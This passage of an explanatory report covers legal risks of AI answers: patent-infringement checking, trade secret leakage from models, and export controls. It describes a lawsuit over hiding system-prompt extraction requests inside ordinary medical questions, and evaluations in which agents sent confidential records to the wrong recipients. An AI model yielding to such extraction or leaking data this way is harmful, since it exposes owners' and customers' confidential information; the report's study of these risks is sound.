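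Under present law, a print file is not itself the patented invention. *Extraterritoriality and Digital Patent Infringement* (2017) confirms this and contrasts it with copyright, where the file can be an infringing copy. The rules on indirect infringement give patent owners limited help. According to the law firm Finnegan, it is uncertain whether a print file is a "component" of the patented product, and a supplier who gives files away may escape contributory infringement because nothing has been sold. Finnegan's *Design Patents* explains that, after the *ClearCorrect* decision, owners cannot use the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, against printing files that come from abroad.

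Holbrook and Osborn propose that selling a file, or offering it for sale, should count as direct infringement, because the seller takes the economic value of the invention. They also consider whether creating the file should count as "making" the product, since printing the product from it takes so little effort. They hesitate because engineers often design around a patent by building and testing digital models, and liability for the models would discourage this work. The same objection applies to AI answers, which engineers can also use to design around patents. The proposal on sales would mainly affect services that charge for finished designs.

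MBHB's *The Impact of 3D printing on Intellectual Property Rights* suggests that patent owners claim the CAD file itself in their patents, so that storing a copy would infringe directly. Holbrook and Osborn doubt that such a claim would be eligible for a patent, and older patents will not contain one.

European rules are stricter on suppliers and more lenient on private users. Under the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, which covers many EU countries, someone who supplies means for an essential element of an invention can be liable if they should have known what the means were for. The agreement does not require a sale, but it is unclear whether a digital file or a chatbot's answer counts as "means". The agreement also exempts private, non-commercial acts, so a gardener who runs the watering script at home would not infringe.

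No court in any country appears to have ruled yet on patent infringement through a model's output. The debate over design files is the closest guide, and it suggests that a provider's risk rises as its system moves from describing an invention to carrying it out.

### Discarding designs that resemble the training data

Andrew Anagnost, chief executive of the design software company Autodesk, says that when its model generates something that looks like an item in the training set, the company discards the result (reported by Wong, 2026, in *AI-Driven Design and IP Laws*). This is a filter for near-copies of shapes instead of text.

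The filter may reduce copying, but it does not test patent claims. Suppose a claim covers any bracket with a hinge, a spring and a locking pin. A new bracket unlike anything in the training data can have all three parts, and the filter will let it through. If the model reproduces a bracket whose patent expired years ago, the filter will discard a design that patent law lets anyone use. Grant Steyer, a patent attorney whom Wong interviewed, called the safeguard a good first step but thought it would be very difficult to build software that spots potential infringement well enough.

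### Searching patents and comparing elements

A proper check of an answer against patents requires what patent lawyers call a freedom-to-operate search. The checker extracts the answer's technical features, searches for patents in force that might cover them, splits each patent's claims into elements, and looks for every element in the answer.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatentAgentBench*, ran the most relevant test. They work for PatSnap, a company that sells patent search, and they gave AI agents access to a commercial search service. For the freedom-to-operate task they took 60 court cases from China, the United States and Europe in which a product had been found to infringe. Each agent received a description of the product and had to find every patent that the court had held infringed and label it high-risk. The researchers tried 27 combinations of seven models and four harnesses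 (a harness is the software that lets a model call tools and work through a task). The benchmark also covers other patent work, including three tasks that bear on checking answers:

| Task | Cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find every infringed patent and label it high-risk | 60 | 55.0% of cases |
| Find every relevant design patent from a picture and label it high-risk | 80 | 1.3% of cases |
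| Match a claim's elements to evidence in supplied documents | 30 | 55.1 out of 100 |
| Find earlier documents that undermine a granted patent | 80 | 55.0% of the known references |

Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 all reached 55% on the first task using the Claude Code harness. The best agents found about three-quarters of the infringed patents in an average case, but a case counted as a success only if the agent found all of them. Changing the harness raised Kimi K3's success rate from 3.3% to 53.3%.

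Agents had trouble judging patents as well as finding them. With one harness, GPT-5.6-Sol found 68.3% of the infringed patents in an average case but labelled only 47.4% as high-risk. The best agent scored 73.9 for listing the elements of a claim, but 55.1 for connecting them to the right evidence. On designs, 26 of the 27 combinations failed every case, usually because the relevant designs never appeared in the search results.

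These figures measure misses but not false alarms. Every product in the freedom-to-operate task infringed at least one patent, and an agent would have lost no marks for labelling every patent it found as high-risk.

Tests of how well models judge novelty give some idea of errors in both directions. To decide whether an invention is new, a patent examiner checks whether a single earlier document discloses every element of the claim. An infringement check is almost the same, but it compares the claim with a product instead of a document and also applies the doctrine of equivalents. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025) introduced an early dataset for judging novelty and found that generative models did so with reasonable accuracy, while classification models struggled.

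*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed test, built from 3,658 claims in European patent applications, mostly in computing and communications. A model received each claim with the closest earlier patent document and had to decide whether the claim was new. Half the claims were new, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The best language model was right 70.7% of the time.

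A small classifier did better, with 75.2%, even though it never saw the earlier document and so could not compare the claim with it. Knappich and colleagues traced much of its success to superficial clues, such as the word "wherein", which applicants often add when they narrow a claim to get it granted. The best language model still scored 67.5% on 278 claims that the researchers selected because the classifier had got them wrong. An accuracy figure for a patent checker therefore means little unless someone has ruled out such shortcuts.

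Small changes to the system also changed the type of error. A 30-billion-parameter model that answered without extended reasoning judged 3.2% of the claims to be new, while a reasoning model of the same size that examined each element separately judged 88.5% to be new. In an infringement check, the first model would find every element in almost every product and flag most lawful ones, and the second would miss most infringing products. Examining elements separately made the largest model better at identifying which element was new, but lowered its accuracy on whole claims from 69.1% to 63.3%.

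A checker has to judge single elements very accurately to give a reliable verdict on a whole claim. The claims in this dataset had about six elements on average. If a checker recognised each element 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would recognise all six in an infringing product only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time. Koomullil proposes a system that uses a proof checker to certify the calculations that combine the element scores. This removes one source of error, but the scores still come from a language model. He has demonstrated the system only on an invented claim.

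None of these tests used answers from a live chatbot, so it is unclear how well such a check would work on them. Hu and colleagues started from product descriptions and Knappich and colleagues from patent documents, both of which are usually more complete than a chatbot's answer. An answer may describe two elements of a claim and leave the user to supply the third, so a checker could not tell from the text alone whether the finished product will infringe.

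### Screening molecules

AI-designed molecules are easier to check than prose, because a chemical structure is complete and has a standard notation. The simplest method is to look the structure up in a database of compounds named or drawn in patents. Software can also measure how similar two molecules are with the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the Jaccard index of their structural features.

Neither method is enough, because many drug patents claim whole families of compounds. A Markush claim, named after an early applicant, describes a fixed core with variable groups attached and lists the options for each group. With four variable positions and 30 options for each, the claim covers

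$$30^4 = 810{,}000$$

compounds. If the patent names 200 of them as examples, an exact lookup will recognise about 0.02% of what the claim covers. Similarity is unreliable too. Two members of the family may look quite different because their attached groups are large, and changing one atom in the core may take a molecule outside the claim altogether.

The right test checks a molecule against each part of the claim. The software checks that the molecule contains the core, that each attached group is among the permitted options, and that no exclusion in the claim applies. When the options form an explicit list, a computer can run this test exactly on thousands of candidate molecules. Specialised databases such as MARPAT, from the chemical information service CAS, index Markush structures for this kind of search. The test is harder to apply to broad terms such as "optionally substituted aryl",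 where someone has to decide what the phrase includes, and to claims to a medical use, which cannot be identified from the structure alone.

A match should usually lead to a warning rather than a block. The U.S. Code allows people to make and use most patented inventions if they do so solely for purposes reasonably related to submitting information to drug regulators. A laboratory may therefore be free to make and test a molecule that it could not sell. The exemption does not cover all early research, and software that checks only a molecule's structure cannot determine whether the research is exempt.

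### Human review before commercial use

For a product that will go on sale, the usual safeguard is still a freedom-to-operate review by a patent lawyer. The lawyer knows what the company plans to make and where it will sell it, which a check on the model's answer does not include. But the review is slow, and Koomullil estimates that it takes tens to hundreds of expert hours for one claim and one product.

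Software can shorten the review but not replace it. *From Patent Expiry to Business Pathways* (2026) argues that patent tools should organise evidence, flag uncertainty and send users to a professional, but should not declare a product legally safe, partly because a fluent summary can hide how uncertain the analysis is. The benchmark results support this approach. A tool that finds three-quarters of the relevant patents saves a lawyer time, but a company that relied on it alone would often miss a relevant patent.

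The review helps only if someone asks for it. Kline's article for Bloomberg Government recommends that companies treat methods obtained from a chatbot as a separate category, record where they came from, and give staff a quick way to consult a patent specialist. He warns that people will avoid a procedure that feels like it stops work completely. He also advises companies to ask AI vendors directly about patent indemnity, since protection against copyright claims does not cover patent claims. A patent search also carries a legal risk, because it can give the company the knowledge required for induced infringement.

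### Why checking every answer is impractical

Roughly three million patents are in force in the United States alone, so a checker cannot compare each answer with every claim. It has to search for a short list of patents first, and it will miss any that the search leaves out. Checking the short list still takes many tokens. Knappich and colleagues needed about 17,000 tokens to compare one claim with one patent document in a single step, and about 129,000 to examine each element separately. An infringement check would also have to read a patent document for each candidate, because the description helps to determine what the claim means. Checking a 500-token answer against 100 candidates would take 1.7 million tokens, at 17,000 per candidate. Since few answers lead to infringement, most of the checker's blocks would probably be wrong.

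Patents are also national. Direct infringement under the U.S. Code requires an act within the United States or an import into it, so a process patented in the United States may be legal to use in a country where the owner never applied for a patent. A checker would need to know where the user intends to make and sell the product. Moving production abroad does not always avoid infringement, because importing a product into the United States can infringe if the process used to make it is patented there.

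A search can't find every pending patent application, because applications generally stay secret for 18 months after filing. The claims may also change before the patent office grants them. A product that passes every check today can therefore infringe a patent that issues next year, so a company has to repeat the search for as long as it sells the product.

Even after finding the right patent, experts disagree about what its claims mean. Holbrook and Osborn cite a study of appeals between 1996 and 2003 in which the higher court reversed the trial court's reading of 34.5% of the disputed claim terms. The rate for ordinary claims is surely lower, because parties tend to appeal the difficult questions, but the reversals show why a checker's answer cannot always be simply right or wrong. The sprinkler script that measures the soil again is a small example.

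Finally, the patent may be invalid, and nobody can infringe an invalid claim. Very broad claims are especially likely to be invalid. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies because the patents did not enable others to make and use the full class. An automatic validity check would have to find the earlier documents that invalidate a patent, and the best agent that Hu and colleagues tested found 55% of the documents that official decisions had relied on. A checker that assumed every granted patent was valid would block some answers to protect claims that a court would strike down.

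## How can a model disclose a trade secret, and what prevents it?

A model can disclose a trade secret that it memorised in training, received along with a user's request, or worked out from public facts. Disclosing a memorised secret or the contents of a confidential file can be unlawful, but working out a secret from public facts usually isn't. The best protection for confidential files is to check who may read them before the model receives them. This check doesn't prevent the model from disclosing secrets that it has already memorised or can infer.

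### The legal test

The official text of the federal statute, govinfo's *Title 18*, protects almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that meets three conditions:

- Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.
- It has actual or potential economic value because of this secrecy.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

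A person misappropriates a secret if they acquire it and know, or have reason to know, that it came from improper means such as theft, bribery, deception or a breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is also misappropriation if the person obtained it improperly, or had reason to know that it came from someone who obtained it improperly or owed a duty to protect it. The statute also covers secrets learned by accident, if the person learns of the mistake before materially changing their position.

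The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has nearly the same three conditions but differs on what counts as improper. It prohibits unauthorised access to documents or files that contain the secret, and any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". Like US law, it allows people to take a product apart to learn how it works, but not if they have a valid legal duty not to do so. A ban on reverse engineering in a service's terms of use therefore matters more in Europe. The directive also has express exceptions for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

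### Secrets memorised in training

Suppose an adhesive maker has discovered that its best glue must cure at exactly 184 °C, and keeps this figure secret. An engineer there pastes the production notes into a personal chatbot account. The provider trains its next model on users' conversations, and a year later the model gives the figure to someone at a competing company.

The engineer has misappropriated the secret by disclosing it in breach of a duty to the company. The provider probably has not, because it had no reason to know that one conversation among millions contained someone else's secret. A convincing notice from the owner could later change that. The competitor's liability depends on whether the answer it received gave it reason to suspect a secret. A temperature alone would not, but an answer that also named the adhesive maker and described the figure as confidential probably would.

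Whether the figure is still a secret depends on how easily other people can get the same answer. US statutes do not define "readily ascertainable", but Sprankling explains in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that most courts consider how much time, effort and money it would take to obtain the information. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a California appeals court noted that even a secret posted on the internet may keep its protection if the posting is obscure or short-lived. Revealing the figure to one user would therefore probably not end its protection. If the model gave the figure to everyone who asked about curing this type of glue, the owner would probably lose that protection.

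An owner who gives a secret to a public chatbot can lose protection immediately. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that OpenAI had taken and sold "frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in January 2026 and did not allow her to file it again. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the court found that she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret. It also found that by using ChatGPT she had shared them with OpenAI, which had no obligation to keep them confidential. The court considered it irrelevant whether she owned ChatGPT's output or whether OpenAI's terms were unfair to her.

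IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* calls *Trinidad* the first decision to confront this issue directly, and concludes that giving secrets to a public AI service without safeguards is legally the same as disclosing them to the world. The case is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because the judge found Trinidad's story highly improbable and other courts had dismissed her similar suits as frivolous. Trinidad had also disclosed her own information, whereas the adhesive maker's engineer acted without the company's consent. A court would therefore ask whether the company had done enough to prevent such disclosures.

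An owner who suspects that a developer has trained a model on stolen files faces a different problem, which is connecting the developer itself to the theft. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through engineers who had left xAI. An earlier version of the claim failed because xAI did not connect OpenAI itself to the alleged taking, according to the court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. xAI amended the claim, but a judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

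Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the court therefore never had to consider how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used the secrets. Proving use may matter a great deal in California, where possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation under *Silvaco v. Intel*, a 2010 decision that Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI* discusses. It is unclear whether training a model on a secret would count as use if the secret never appears in the model's answers.

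### Secrets in the model's context

A model's context is everything it receives with a request. This includes the user's question, any files the system retrieves, and the system instructions, a hidden text in which the developer tells the model how to behave. A fault can also add another customer's material to the context.

The provider's legal position is weakest when it discloses a customer's files. If it stores the adhesive maker's production notes under a confidentiality agreement, it knows it has a duty to protect them. Giving them to another customer would probably breach that agreement. It also fits the statute's wording closely, although the provider could argue that it never knowingly disclosed anything. A leak to one outsider does not make the curing temperature readily ascertainable, but a fault that exposed it to everyone might.

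System instructions are harder to classify, because the model may reveal them to anyone who asks in the right way. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, accusing it of hiding requests for the assistant's instructions inside ordinary medical questions. The complaint also alleged that Pathway had used stolen medical credentials to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

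Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, compare system instructions to a program's source code, which can remain a trade secret after the program goes on sale because it is hard to reconstruct from the finished product. But developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a user may get the instructions just by asking. Gershenson and Pope think a court could decide that anything a legitimate user can obtain this way is readily ascertainable, treat the prompting as lawful reverse engineering, or treat it as improper means because it breaks the terms of use. The case for improper means is clearly stronger if the user logged in with someone else's credentials.

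No court decided the question in the OpenEvidence cases. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, but it kept the right to sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity. But OpenEvidence withdrew its trade secret and copyright claims in that case after the defendants argued that any member of the public could have asked the assistant the same questions. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* explains that the contract claims survived, and advises developers to prohibit such prompting in their terms of use. Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026.

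### Secrets inferred from public facts

A model might also work out the adhesive maker's secret without having seen it. The company's patent may give a range of temperatures, a supplier's data sheet may show where the resin starts to break down, and a job advertisement may mention a particular oven. Together, these could point to 184 °C.

In most such cases nobody has misappropriated anything, because the statute expressly allows independent derivation and reverse engineering. Gershenson and Pope give the example of a YouTuber who spent a year analysing Coca-Cola with borrowed laboratory equipment and produced a recipe that he called chemically identical. Sprankling thinks courts might nevertheless treat some uses of AI to discover an existing secret as improper means. This view has some precedent, since a federal appeals court held in 1970 that photographing a half-built DuPont chemical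 plant from an aircraft was improper, even though the flight was legal. But that case differs from one in which a model combines published documents, because DuPont had tried to hide what the photographers saw.

The greater threat to owners is that their information may stop being a trade secret. Traditionally, a secret is not readily ascertainable just because someone could in theory piece it together from scattered public clues. In one case, a fireworks company's list of potential customers qualified for protection partly because the company had spent hundreds of hours making cold calls. Sprankling expects courts to measure the required effort by what AI can do, and a model might compile such a list in minutes. The owner might then have to prove that no publicly available system could produce the same information from a similar prompt.

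IPWatchdog knew of no reported decision on the discovery of a trade secret through AI, but it expects courts to treat this like discovery through any other public source. It also mentions the argument that information this easy to find never deserved protection. That argument is convincing for a customer list that a model can compile from one simple request. It is weaker if the user had to supply most of the clues, because choosing the right ones may take the kind of expertise that makes a secret valuable.

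### Why matching the text of a secret fails

Deduplication does not remove a secret that occurs only once in the training data, and a verbatim-match filter can block a secret only if its owner supplies it for the index. Most owners will not give their most valuable information to an outside provider, and doing so without a confidentiality agreement could end its legal protection. Even if the adhesive maker supplied its secret, the filter would need a very short entry to catch it. A ten-word sentence from the production notes would not match the answer "try 184 degrees", and an entry of just "184" would also block bus timetables and page references that contain that number.

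An answer can even disclose the secret without containing the number. Suppose a competitor knows that the temperature is a whole number of degrees from 150 to 213, which leaves 64 possibilities. If the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is it above 181?" truthfully, each answer can halve the number of possibilities. Since

$$2^6 = 64$$

six answers of one word each are enough to find the temperature. No filter that examines the answers one at a time could detect this by their wording.

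Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, showed that a secret in a model's context leaves statistical traces in the model's answers to unrelated requests. Filters that look for particular words do not detect these traces.

### Memorised text can return after further training

A model that never recites a text in ordinary use may still have memorised it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further training on an ordinary writing task, then measured how much of 81 copyrighted books the models reproduced when prompted with plot descriptions. Before the extra training, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of an average book, counting every match of five words or more, and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs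 of more than 460 words. Training on one novelist's work also led models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors.

The models had already memorised these books before the extra training. The evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer has published in versions from before and after its training as an assistant. The original version reproduced up to 92% of the text of the books tested on it. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further training on the same novelist's work raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The training that makes an assistant decline to recite had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it.

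The coverage figures are higher than a single answer would typically produce, because they combine the matches from 100 attempts at each passage. In the tests on authors not used in training, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs that short matter little in copyright law, but nine words can be enough to disclose a trade secret such as a curing temperature.

*Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026), a trade secret lawyer's commentary on the experiment, identifies two risks for companies. A company may count a vendor's assurance that models do not store data among its "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets, and that assurance may be false. A company that further trains a commercial model on its own files might also accidentally cause the model to reproduce someone else's secrets. Tishler sees no reason why models would reproduce novels but not confidential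 business information.

There is good reason to expect a smaller effect for trade secrets. The models reproduced more of the books that had more readers (rank correlation 0.70), and popular books appear on the web in many copies and quotations. A confidential memo that entered the training data once is much less likely to be memorised. A leaked document that has spread across many websites is more like the books in the experiment. In either case, a vendor cannot show that a secret is absent from its model merely by showing that the model declines to reveal it.

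### Keeping confidential data out of training

The simplest way to prevent a model from memorising a secret is not to train it on that secret. Many providers offer business customers a contract that excludes their data from training. According to IPWatchdog, Anthropic, for example, does not store qualifying enterprise customers' inputs or outputs except to comply with the law or combat misuse. No court has decided whether such a contract is a reasonable measure on its own. IPWatchdog argues that it should help, because it works like a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, but that courts will also consider access limits, written policies and staff training.

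The contract protects only information sent through the company's account. The engineer who pasted production notes into a personal chatbot had accepted consumer terms that may allow training, and the company might never find out. According to IPWatchdog, a complete ban on AI tools is unrealistic because employees will use them anyway, and companies should give staff an approved service. A company can also run a model on its own computers, if it can afford to. These measures don't protect secrets already leaked onto the web, where a developer may collect them without recognising them as secrets.

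Companies face the same problem internally when they train a model further on their own files. If those files include the salary database, any employee who uses the model may be able to get salaries from it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a model trained on restricted files should carry the same restrictions. Under the strictest version of this rule, only people allowed to read all the files could use the model, so the company would have to train several models or leave out the most sensitive files.

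### Checking permissions before retrieval

Retrieval avoids much of this problem because the documents stay outside the model. The system can check who is asking before it fetches anything, in four steps:

1. Each document carries a list of the people or groups who may read it.
2. The user logs in, so the system knows who is asking.
3. The search covers only the documents that this user may read.
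4. The model receives the results and writes its answer.

If a restricted document never reaches the model, the model cannot quote, paraphrase or hint at it, whatever the user asks. Withholding the document also avoids the weaknesses of text matching, because the secret does not have to be recognised in the answer. Of the secrets covered in this section, only those in retrieved files have such a simple and complete safeguard.

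When several people share a conversation, the system has to check all of them. If $P(u)$ is the set of documents that person $u$ may read, an answer visible to $n$ people should draw only on

$$P(u_1) \cap P(u_2) \cap \dots \cap P(u_n)$$

which contains the documents that every one of them may read. Suppose a manager asks an assistant about a planned merger in a group chat. If the system checks only the manager's permissions, everyone in the chat learns about the merger.

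*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, reports a test in which enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, and a system with a true leak rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of showing none in 1,000 queries, so the result alone is weak evidence. The better reason to trust the method is that the model never receives the restricted documents. The survey also reports that some defences that rely on document labels remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong, and in a large company many labels probably are wrong.

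A low leak rate in testing can also come from poor search. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal assistants would withhold an owner's protected facts from people who should not receive them. Assistants that withheld a fact had usually failed to find it. One system used keyword search, and on about 77% of 73 questions testing this, its top ten results did not include the conversation containing the protected fact. Better search would make such an assistant more useful to its owner but also make it leak more.

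Permission checks cannot protect system instructions, because the model needs those instructions for every request. The only dependable approach is to leave secrets out of the instructions. Steptoe recommends keeping sensitive logic in parts of the system that the model does not expose to users, and giving the model only the information it needs for the current question.

Permission checks also can't protect secrets that a model infers. The patent, the data sheet and the job advertisement in the adhesive example are public, so there is no access to restrict. A provider could try to block the inference itself, but the blocked answer would usually be lawful. The adhesive maker has more control, since it can take care over what its patents and job advertisements reveal.

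### Agents that share too much

An agent that works for an employee normally has the employee's permissions, so it can read confidential files lawfully and then send them to the wrong person. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 125 invented office scenarios, in which an agent had to search a company's emails, chats and other records and then write to someone. In the standard setup, each scenario contained four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. Another AI system judged the results and agreed with human reviewers in 83% to 91% of cases.

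The nine models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Scenarios with any leak | Sensitive items leaked | Necessary items delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it delivered only about half of what recipients needed. Across the nine models, those that delivered more tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem. The agents were more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, and they leaked more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate. They seem to have been roughly able to tell who counts as an outsider, but poor at judging which facts a particular colleague should not see.

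Newer agents still make such mistakes. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee or handling a refund, without anyone trying to trick them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report that no agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task successfully but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong people.

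The institutes' judges examined each action the agents took, including the text of every email, because an agent can leak a password in an email and then give the user a harmless summary. A filter that reads only the agent's final reply would miss the leak. Baek and colleagues counted separately the cases in which an agent failed before it reached any sensitive information, since otherwise an incompetent agent would look safe.

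Permissions can prevent some of these leaks if the system checks the recipient's as well as the sender's. Before an email goes out, the system can check whether the recipient may read every document the agent used to write it. This is stricter than necessary, because the agent may have used a confidential file only to find a meeting date. The check also does not help with outside recipients, who have no permissions in the company's system, or with single sentences that are more sensitive than the document around them.

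### Scanners for confidential data

Companies already use data-loss-prevention software to scan outgoing emails and uploads, and they can use it on an AI system's answers too. The software typically looks for a combination of patterns, keywords and fingerprints of confidential documents. Patterns work well for payment card numbers, which have a fixed length and a final digit calculated from the others, but less well for a trade secret such as a curing temperature, which has no such structure.

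A company that runs its own scanner can fingerprint its secrets without sharing them, but most fingerprints depend on wording, so a paraphrase gets past them. More advanced scanners use classifiers to recognise confidential subjects. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that the share of confidential cases caught by filters of this general kind fell to 74.35% when users did not name the project. A miss rate of about 26% is far too high for a company's main defence, but such a scanner could still catch careless mistakes after a permission check.

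### Planted markers

An owner can also put a unique random string in each confidential document and watch for it in a model's answers. A string of 16 random letters and digits has

$$36^{16} \approx 8 \times 10^{24}$$

possible values, so a match is almost never a coincidence. The owner can give the string to a provider without revealing the secret, and a simple verbatim-match filter can then block any answer that contains it.

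However, the filter misses every answer that contains the secret without the marker, including nearly all paraphrases. Markers are more useful as evidence. If a model produces the marker, the document was almost certainly in its training data or context, which could help an owner prove that a developer used stolen files. Failure to produce the marker proves little, since models rarely memorise a string they have seen once.

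### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only safeguard here that gives a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from any one piece of training data. Imagine two training collections, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training method $M$ satisfies the guarantee if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

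and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the extra record can change the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without the adhesive maker's notes had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular sentence from them, training on the notes could raise that to about seven in a million.

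To achieve this, the training software limits how far each record can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to every update. The noise hides the effect of single records but makes learning less efficient, so the developer needs more computing power and still gets a weaker model. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in it and said it performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

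The guarantee of differential privacy is strongest for a secret that occurs only once, where deduplication cannot help. It weakens quickly with repetition. If the same secret occurs in $k$ records, the limit becomes roughly $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which for ten records and $\varepsilon = 2$ is about 485 million, too high to be useful. A developer would therefore need to deduplicate the data first. Differential privacy also treats every record alike, so the model learns less about rare but harmless facts.

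Developers can also apply differential privacy to retrieved documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists methods that add noise to words, names, search results or the answer itself, and notes that they commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. Some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid when a question concerns a single document. An employee who asks what a particular contract says needs an answer based on that contract, but differential privacy limits how much an answer can depend on any one document. It is better suited to questions about many documents at once, such as what the most common complaint is in a thousand customer letters.

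### Unlearning

If a secret is already in a model, the owner may want the developer to remove it. The surest method is to delete the secret from the data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is too expensive to do for every complaint. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it can also fail if altered copies remain in the data.

Unlearning is a cheaper alternative. The developer briefly trains the existing model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the secret, usually by lowering the probability of the unwanted text while training on other material to preserve the model's abilities. Too strong a change makes the model worse at related subjects, such as the general chemistry of adhesives, while too weak a change leaves it able to disclose the secret.

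A developer cannot confirm that unlearning has worked just by asking the model for the secret. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the novels also seemed to be gone until further training brought them back. The models in that experiment had been trained as assistants and had not been through unlearning, but a reliable test of unlearning would have to include the same kind of further training. The owner also has to tell the developer what to remove, so the developer should sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving the secret.

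## When is an AI answer an export of controlled technical data?

An AI answer that gives controlled technical information to a foreign person is probably an export under US law, even if nobody at the provider read it. The same answer given to a US citizen in the United States is not an export. It is much less clear how many AI answers contain controlled information, because models learn mostly from public text and the law exempts most public information.

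### The two US systems

The United States controls exports through two main sets of regulations. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the U.S. Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and, much more loosely, most other goods. Both control information about the items as well as the items themselves.

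The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines "technical data" under ITAR mainly as information required to design, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a military item, in forms such as blueprints, photographs and instructions. The term also covers classified information about such items, anything under an invention secrecy order, and directly related software. It excludes the science, mathematics and engineering that schools and universities commonly teach, general descriptions of a system, and information in the public domain.

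The EAR's counterpart is "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency, DTSA, defines this as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item, in any form from a conversation to a table of figures. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, controls apply only to information required to reach the performance that put an item on the control list, according to the peace research institute SIPRI. If the list covers lathes above a certain precision, instructions for reaching that precision are controlled technology, but instructions for painting the lathe are not.

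Even then, an exporter may not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes being "subject to the EAR" from needing a licence, which other parts of the regulations determine. ITAR is stricter and requires approval for any export of technical data unless an exemption applies.

Under both systems, sending information abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export). CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*, a copy of the ITAR rule, applies this to technical data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies it to technology and to source code, which people write and read, but not to object code, which machines run. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a written exchange with a foreign person can be a release. A chatbot conversation fits that description fairly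 well, although the rule was presumably written for exchanges between two people.

### "Published" and "public domain"

The two systems differ on what counts as public. The EAR's exemption is broad. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting unclassified technology on a website that anyone can visit normally counts as publishing it.

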